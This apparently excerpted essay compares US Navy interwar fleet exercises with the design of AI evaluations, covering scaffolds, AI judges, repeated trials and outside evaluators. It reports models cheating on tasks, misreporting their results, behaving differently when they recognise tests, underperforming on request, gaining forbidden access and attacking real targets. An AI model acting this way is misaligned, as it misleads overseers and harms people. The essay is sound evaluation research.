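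Tests of real work have found a similar gap. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability. METR's November update also included work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

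Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the strongest conclusion from such results. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. One extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from actual work (about 12 minutes).

Much of this difference comes from what each side measures. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a program can score, and acknowledges that they are cleaner than most paid work. Its human times also come from people new to the task, who take longer than a colleague who knows the project. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an estimate converted from a general index of capability, so an error in that conversion would make METR's chart look less accurate even though METR did not make the error. His evidence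 is a good reason not to treat a week-long horizon as a week of an employee's work, but it does not contradict METR's finding that models are rapidly becoming able to complete longer tasks of the kind it tests.

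## What makes an AI evaluation confirm what its designers expect?

METR chooses tasks that a program can score, so its time horizons leave out any ability that can't be scored automatically. Every evaluation involves a similar choice, because somebody has to decide what counts as success before the model starts. Testers also decide how much help the model gets and who judges its work. Each of these decisions can produce the result the designers expect for reasons that have little to do with the model.

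### What the score can record

In one cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems. It would have received the same score as a model that gave up after a minute. The rules at Newport in 1924 had similarly settled in advance roughly how many bombs would hit at Siargao.

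An answer key can also mark a good answer wrong. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, describes two cases from a benchmark he built on Australian clinical policy. Some questions had no single recommended course of action, so a key that required one marked the honest answer wrong. On another question, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer, and an AI checking the key agreed with them rather than with the original policy document. If Epstein had taken its advice, his benchmark would have rewarded the shared mistake. He offers both cases as illustrations, not as a measure of how often this happens.

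Epstein also argues that testers can make this worse by refining a scoring guide until all the judges agree. Judges agree most easily about behaviour the guide describes, so they may have nowhere to record an honest refusal or a deceptive shortcut. He has not yet tested this idea.

Expectations can also affect how people read the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with a built-in opportunity to cheat. On almost all of the tasks, the model seemed never to cheat. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code.

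### How hard the testers tried

Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and controls what it sees at each step. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Princeton, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent in late 2025 with the Princeton team's own scaffold, but 78 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The team also corrected some grading errors, which raised the score further, and now declares the benchmark solved on its results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

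The choice of scaffold even reversed the ranking of two models. With the Princeton scaffold, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51 percent, nine points above its successor. With Claude Code, it scored 42 percent, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, and fell far behind the newer model. A tester who used only the Princeton scaffold would have reported a small decline between the two models and missed a large improvement.

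*ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds that use the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 300 faults in real software. The best scaffold fixed 147 faults, and the others fixed between 102 and 119. Of the 300 faults, 184 were fixed by at least one scaffold but only 52 by all five. Part of the difference between 147 and 184 is probably luck, since five runs of the best scaffold would also have fixed more faults than one run.

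*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap from a 2025 study, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with more. It also cites Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited 4,766 papers and found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier of its time on a general index of AI capability.

The kind of effort matters as well as the amount. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a study that measured each part of a scaffold separately. Tools added 3.3 percentage points to the score and long-term memory added 5.6, but new standing instructions on their own lowered it by 2.3. A tester who tried only new instructions might have concluded that the model could not score any higher.

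Better scaffolds do not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither specialised tool outperformed METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark but did not improve it on another, so testers cannot correct for weak elicitation by adding a standard amount to the score.

The gain from scaffolding also depends on the model and the task. Across 72 runs, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found large gains but less room for improvement in stronger models. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a scaffold roughly doubled weaker models' success on the easiest computer tasks, but success on the hardest tasks remained low.

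The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, testers who run it six times have a 94 percent chance of seeing only failures. With a hundred runs, they have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one success. A tester who expects failure may well stop after six failed runs, while one who expects success will probably look for a fault in the setup. *Langley* likewise flew eight aircraft until Reeves arrived, believing the ship could carry more.

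### Who decides whether the model succeeded

AI models now often judge other models' work when no program can check it. Epstein used the methods of war-game umpires to measure how much the judging procedure affects the result. He tested this with a game about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, whose seven roles included the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator. The players followed a fixed script, and nine games of 42 actions each produced 378 actions to judge.

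For each action, the player stated its chance of success and gave arguments for and against. The adjudicator turned these into a target number and sometimes a bonus. The action succeeded if a 20-sided die roll plus any bonus reached the target. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the adjudicator. In his example, a player claims a 60 percent chance and rolls a 10. Under the rulebook, the target is 9 and the bonus is 2, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging without the rulebook, sets a target of 12 and no bonus, so it fails.

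| Way of ruling | Who sets the target | Similar way of grading AI | Outcomes that changed when the same judge ruled again | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's, out of 378 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | Fixed scoring rule | None | None |
| Semi-rigid | An AI judge that adjusts the rulebook's number | Scoring guide that the judge may adjust | 2.9% (Claude Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 18 to 20 |
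| Free | An AI judge with no rulebook | Overall impression | 15.9% (Claude Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38 to 47 |
| Panel | The median of four AI judges | Jury | Not measured | 40 |

Both judges were much less consistent when they ruled freely. Swapping one judge for the other changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. A tester who wants repeatable results should therefore focus first on how much freedom the judge has, and then on which model to use.

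The panel's 40 changes raised the number of passed actions only from 271 under the rulebook to 279, because 24 failures became passes and 16 passes became failures. Anyone who compared only the pass rates would have thought the panel and the rulebook agreed on nearly everything.

These changes matter most when a conclusion depends on a few rulings. The game's finding that players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents depended on 190 rulings, and it held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run. Another finding, that the next generation of agents would take up its predecessors' work, depended on only 15. It held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games changed every time Epstein reran a judge. An unexpected capability may at first appear in only a few runs, where one inconsistent ruling could hide it or falsely suggest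 it.

The panel's judges gave no useful warning of where its outcome would differ from the rulebook's. They could answer that they were not sure, but none did so in 1,511 rulings, and disagreement among them did not predict the differences.

Epstein measured how stable each method's judgments were, not whether they were correct. The game has no right answers, and no human experts have judged the same actions, so the steadier method may be repeating the same errors. The Navy's tables for anti-aircraft fire were also consistent but wrong. His rulebook also starts from the player's own estimate, which would reward a player who exaggerated. He used a single scenario and has not yet tried the four methods on ordinary graded evaluations of AI work, so applying the results there is an inference. He also runs a consultancy that designs war games and could profit if AI testers adopted its methods.

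The way of ruling is one part of a longer comparison, in which Epstein matches eleven war-gaming principles with failures in AI evaluation. He starts from Downes-Martin's argument that umpires are the most powerful players, and applies it to the judge and whoever writes the scoring guide. Other failures on his list include:

- verdicts for which nobody recorded a reason
- refusals that testers discard or count as failures
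- headline claims that depend on a handful of graded items
- setups that push a model towards a behaviour, which the testers then report as the model's choice

Epstein's experiment covers six of the eleven at least partly. The other five are still only arguments.

### Developers who test their own models

Epstein's list also includes "Designers mark their own homework". He admits this applies to his own experiment, because his organisation was again judging its own game.

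AI developers benefit from high scores on useful work, which help to sell a model, and from low scores on dangerous abilities, which make it easier to release. A company could get both without dishonesty if its staff worked hard to raise the first kind of score and soon stopped trying to raise the second. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance similarly tested its own magnetic exploder and was wrong about it for years, without any sign of cheating.

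But developers are also best placed to test a model fully. OpenAI removed safeguards for its ExploitGym tests, which an outside tester could have done only with the company's help.

One safeguard developers cite is publishing their methods and doubts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its conclusions could be wrong, including that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which may catch mistakes but is hardly an independent check.

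Outside review can be more independent, depending on the terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could not check the evidence behind Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its own conclusions, so the reviewers could still criticise that reasoning in public.

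Government testers can go further by running their own tests. UK AISI tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before release to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. The tests still required Anthropic's cooperation. According to Forkast, the framework that gave the US government early access to GPT-5.6 was also voluntary.

Outside tests may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for developers, has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its staff inside AI companies. But the argument clearly holds for one of the models involved, which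 OpenAI never intended to release and which a pre-release test would therefore have missed.

OpenAI has also tried making predictions that could prove wrong. To make them, it has a new model continue conversations from real use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded in advance how often it expected to see 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in real use, which makes the test an experiment in McCue's sense rather than a demonstration.

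### When the model recognises the test

Conversations from real use are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, models suspected an evaluation about as often in simulations based on these conversations as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, was once rare. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned this suspicion unprompted in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. The summary of his talk gives a later figure of 20.6 percent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about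 29 percent of transcripts. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

The highest figure comes from the work behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also gives this figure. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how much it can do. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside an AI lab and looked for sabotage.

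The 96 percent is the share of cases in which the model considered the possibility. It does not mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result.

Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring behaviour, because reviewers looked at the model's internal activity for signs that it had treated a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer or less safe than it was.

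The rates do not always rise. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning an alignment evaluation in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may only have mentioned them less often.

A model's assumptions about a test's purpose may affect its behaviour more than its awareness of being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models gaming the tests would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results a lot, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from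 a true one. The Navy's submarine captains had also adapted to their drills, which punished them for letting their periscopes be seen.

In a small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the words "agent behaviour" hint at the benchmark's purpose. It is tentative, since peralice did the work in a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison.

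In both studies, the testers' apparent purpose affected the model's behaviour. If a model correctly guesses that a test is meant to detect cheating and then does not cheat, the result will confirm the expectations of designers who believe the model is honest. This evidence is mostly about how models behave, so it does not establish that they hide their capabilities. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises UK AISI's finding that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, with no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

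A model can also mistake the real world for a test. During one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its belief that it was in a test cannot fully explain the attacks. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called the situation a simulation.

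## How should an AI evaluation be designed to reveal an unexpected capability?

Claude Mythos 5 apparently sometimes mistook real targets for simulated ones, which officers in a Fleet Problem never did. Testing a fleet was also easier than testing an AI model in several other ways, so a method that worked for the Navy may not work for AI.

The Navy's officers all knew which new weapons to watch, even though they disagreed about how much damage aircraft could do. An AI company may begin training a model without knowing whether it will improve most at mathematics, at breaking into computers or at something nobody measures. The Navy also had more time. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* took part in exercises for about a decade, so officers could study one year's result and try again with the same ships. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Opus 4.5 in less than three months.

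World War II showed which of the Navy's conclusions were right. AI testers can compare their results with what a model does in ordinary use, but ordinary use covers only what people happen to ask of the model. Nobody wants to wait for that kind of evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

AI testers have one large advantage over the Navy, because they can easily repeat a trial many times. They can copy a model, restart it from the same point and change one thing. The Navy could not send *Saratoga* back to the Galápagos a hundred times to see how often the carrier would meet battleships in the fog.

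*How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023) is one of the few direct comparisons between carriers and AI. Daniels discusses how the Pentagon should adopt AI rather than how to discover what a model can do. He thinks the Navy experimented well partly because it had a specific opponent, Japan, which American strategists had identified as their main Pacific rival as early as 1905. He also credits the Navy's realistic scenarios and its rigorous analysis afterwards. He warns that war games will mislead the military if they assume that AI performs consistently, which fits the unreliability Google's researchers later found on easy questions.

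His advice to plan around one named rival is less useful for finding unexpected capabilities. Planning for Japan made the Navy think about long distances and island bases, but focusing on one great fleet battle also led the college to recommend cruisers without torpedoes. Testers looking for unexpected capabilities need some trials that are not designed around a particular threat.

Daniels sees two main limits to the comparison. First, the carrier changed one kind of warfare, while AI has many separate uses, and success in one setting does not guarantee success in another. Second, private companies lead AI development. The fleet, the college and the General Board all belonged to the Navy, but a government that wants to test a new AI model generally has to get it from a company. The first limit has become more serious since he wrote, because general-purpose models now lead in robot control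 as well as mathematics, so a test of one field may miss a change in another.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of its attempts. Testers who run ten attempts have only about an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed even once (1 − 0.98^10). With 150 attempts, the chance rises to about 95 percent. The Navy held 21 Fleet Problems in 18 years, so 150 would have taken almost 130 years at that rate.

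More attempts also create more chances for a scoring mistake. The table assumes that the judge wrongly passes 1 percent of failed attempts. Its last column gives the highest success rate that testers could not rule out with 95 percent confidence if they saw only failures.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one real success, if the model succeeds 2% of the time | Chance of at least one false pass, if the model cannot do the task | Highest success rate still plausible after nothing but failures |
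|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 6% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 2% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.6% |

After 150 attempts, testers will probably see at least one pass whether or not the model has the ability. Requiring five passes before raising an alarm would cut the rate of false alarms from 78 percent to about 2 percent, but it would also cut the chance of detecting the real ability to 46 percent. Examining each pass would be better, because a model with the ability would produce about three real successes and one or two false ones, few enough for a person to read.

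Adding more tests makes the problem worse. Suppose testers look for 20 abilities with 150 attempts each, the model has only one of them, and the judge wrongly passes 1 percent of failures. The testers should expect about three real successes and 30 false passes, so roughly ten out of every eleven passes would be wrong. A second check with the same error rate would remove nearly all the false passes if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, but two AI judges may well share a mistake. An error rate of 1 percent may also be too optimistic for a judge with no fixed rules, since Epstein's judges changed about 15 percent of outcomes on a second run, though in both directions.

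The arithmetic also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but that chance depends on the model's tools and instructions, and repeating a test with the wrong ones will not reveal the ability. Suppose the model can succeed with only one of 15 combinations of tools and instructions, and succeeds in 20 percent of attempts with that one. A tester who picks one combination at random and runs it 150 times has about a 7 percent chance of seeing the ability. Running each combination ten times takes the same number of attempts and raises the chance to 89 percent.

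### Opponents and future models

Simple arithmetic supports repeated attempts, but the argument for most of the Navy's other practices is by analogy. Epstein found no earlier study that compared war-game umpires' methods while holding everything else fixed, and his own experiment measured how consistent judges were, not whether testers discovered more.

| Design feature | Naval basis | Support from AI testing |
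|---|---|---|
| Free play against an opponent | Fleet Problems and Newport games | Analogy only |
| Assuming a later model's tools or skill | Newport's rules for future aircraft | Analogy only |
| Recording events separately from rulings | Yarnell's report of 1932 | Epstein proposes it but has not tested it |
| Reviewing behaviour the score ignores | Study of the Panama raid | The Hugging Face incident, but no controlled test |
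| Independent and rotating judges | Umpires who knew guns better than bombs | Epstein partly tested it, for consistency only |
| Open critique | The reviews after each Fleet Problem | Analogy only |
| A decision fixed in advance | The torpedo rule of 1943 | Analogy only |

Free play helps because an opponent looks for weaknesses that the test's designers did not think of. The Siargao game showed that a fleet could lose its fighters while they waited to land, though nobody had designed it to show that. AI models have already played in war games, and Epstein cites two studies from 2024 that compared the models' choices with those of human experts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has also stress-tested the monitors OpenAI uses to watch its models. That comes closer to a contest, since a monitor's weaknesses matter most when something is trying to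 get past it.

A skilled opponent takes time and money, and free play makes causes hard to trace. Epstein used scripted players for this reason. Once players can react to a ruling, a different result on the fifth turn may come from anything that changed on the second. Free play is therefore better for finding a capability than for measuring it. The Navy used both kinds of test. The game exposed the problem of slow landings, and *Langley*'s crew then worked on landing times at sea.

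Newport also let its players use aircraft that the Navy did not yet have. AI testers could similarly help a model with the one step it usually fails. Suppose a job has ten steps, and the model succeeds 95 percent of the time at nine of them but only 5 percent of the time at the tenth. It will finish the whole job in about 3 percent of attempts, which makes the danger look remote. If an expert supplies the difficult step, it will finish in about 63 percent. The testers then know which single improvement would let the model do the whole job, and they can watch for it.

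Epstein's exercise included a role for next-generation AI agents, but its players were scripted, so it could not show what such agents might choose to do. Trials in which players make real choices would need experts to decide which future abilities are plausible, and someone would have to revise those guesses as new models arrived, as the college did with its rule for dive bombing.

The obvious objection is that the flight-deck cruiser succeeded only in games. Testers should therefore report such a result as conditional and write down the assumption it depends on, as Rubel asks war-game umpires to do.

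### Keeping the record apart from the ruling

Yarnell could prove that his aircraft had reached Oahu, but umpires had to estimate what the bombs had done. Epstein proposes a similar division between checking and judging for AI evaluations. A program would record everything it could check, such as which tools the model used and which limits it broke, and a judge would rule only on the rest. The testers would then publish how much of the score the judge decided. If a judge decides 15 points out of 100, a different judge can change the total by at most 15.

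This would not settle close comparisons. If one model has 70 points from the ledger and another has 68, the judge can still decide which one comes first, but a reader would know that the ranking depended on the judge.

A ledger takes work to build and can record only what its designers thought to include. It can also be wrong, like the torpedo depth recorder that had the same error as the depth control. For the same reason, testers should not rely on a model's own account of its work. Fable 5.2's account did not match its code.

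Complete records also let people look for behaviour that the evaluation doesn't score. OpenAI has agreed to let METR study misbehaviour in its largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). According to the company's plan, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It is looking for misbehaviour rather than new abilities, but the two can appear together, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

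Reading the records takes the most effort. If three of 3,000 attempts contain something important, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Testers can have an AI model search all the records, but it may overlook anything its instructions don't describe. People who search thousands of records for anything strange will always find something, so the review is a good source of suspicions, which testers should then confirm with new runs.

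### Who should judge?

Interwar umpires tended to have the same gap in their knowledge of bombing. Testers can reduce the risk of shared gaps by rotating judges or using several at once. Epstein tried a panel of four AI models. Removing one member changed 3.8 percent of outcomes on average, whereas replacing a single judge with another changed 7.9 percent. He notes that the comparison is uneven, since losing one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only one. He also reached all four models through the same service, so a fault there could have affected the whole panel. He plans to have people check 40 of the rulings but has not yet done so.

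With human judges, it also matters who employs them and what they are allowed to see. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a possible law for developers of the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the details. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test these models for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Following a defined procedure, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use. Companies would also have to give evaluators working on their premises "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices.

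Apollo Research gives a good reason for having evaluators inside AI companies. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where employees run the model. An outsider who receives only the finished model cannot check those procedures.

Some companies have started giving outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

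OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, sent six people for four months, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks the work of Goodfire, another of the four, looks much like a contractor's.

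David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to control. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing but a start-up cannot. For example, a $5 million evaluation would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Sacks also says that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

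Anthropic's position adds to the suspicion. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive first asked for limits.

The objection is strong against a law that covers every model, but Amodei's proposal covers frontier models, so most small custom models would presumably be exempt. A start-up that tried to build a frontier model would still face the cost. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and alter. This makes the choice harder, because including those models would create the burden Sacks describes and exempting them would leave the risk. Anthropic's motives are a reason to check its evidence rather than ignore it, as Yarnell's were when he asked for more carriers.

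*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. The threat of lawsuits would give companies a reason to test carefully. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and a company could keep a worrying result to itself until then.

Other critics think that outside evaluators will be too weak. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators keep full control over what they write, have no other significant business with the companies and accept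 no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would protect evaluators' honesty but would not give them the power to stop anything.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would rely on independent organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. A White House body has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

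### After a surprising result

The closest equivalent in AI to a Fleet Problem's critique would be for evaluators to publish their methods and disagreements. AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to engage several organisations and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with company staff.

Epstein suggests that every evaluation using an AI judge include a standard paragraph on how much freedom the judge had, how often it contradicted itself, what a human check found and how many rulings each conclusion depended on. When he wrote one for his own study, he had to admit that he had not recorded the exact versions of the judges and that no person had checked their rulings. This is a small sign that the standard paragraph works, since a reader might otherwise have missed these gaps.

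His software can also show a player the judge's reasoning and allow one reply before the dice roll. He could not test whether these replies improve the rulings, because scripted players cannot reply. Officers at a critique could also dispute an umpire's ruling, but only after the exercise.

Openness about evaluations carries risks. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. The Navy faced a similar problem because the Japanese listened in on its exercises. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models. A company can reduce these risks by showing the full evidence to several outside evaluators and publishing only their reasoning, but the public then has to trust the evaluators.

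A critique can also end without a decision. A rule written beforehand, like the Bureau of Ordnance's 1943 order on torpedo testing, might have forced the Navy to settle Pratt and Wiley's disagreement about the Panama raid. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

According to Stanton, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before using it for research on more capable ones. This gives testers time to look, but a waiting period alone does not establish which findings would extend the wait.

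Evaluators can plan how to respond to a surprise without knowing what it will be. A rule could require testers to pause whenever a model does something that the test was supposed to make impossible, and to resume only after someone outside the team has reviewed the records. Such a rule would have stopped the tests when an OpenAI agent gained forbidden internet access in late May 2026, about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

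Pausing after any pass on a dangerous task would cause delays, many of them unnecessary. At the 1 percent error rate used earlier, testers would interrupt 78 percent of harmless tests with 150 attempts. A company under pressure to release a model would soon ignore the rule. It would be more likely to follow a rule that gave testers a day or two to check the pass and stopped the work only if the pass was real.
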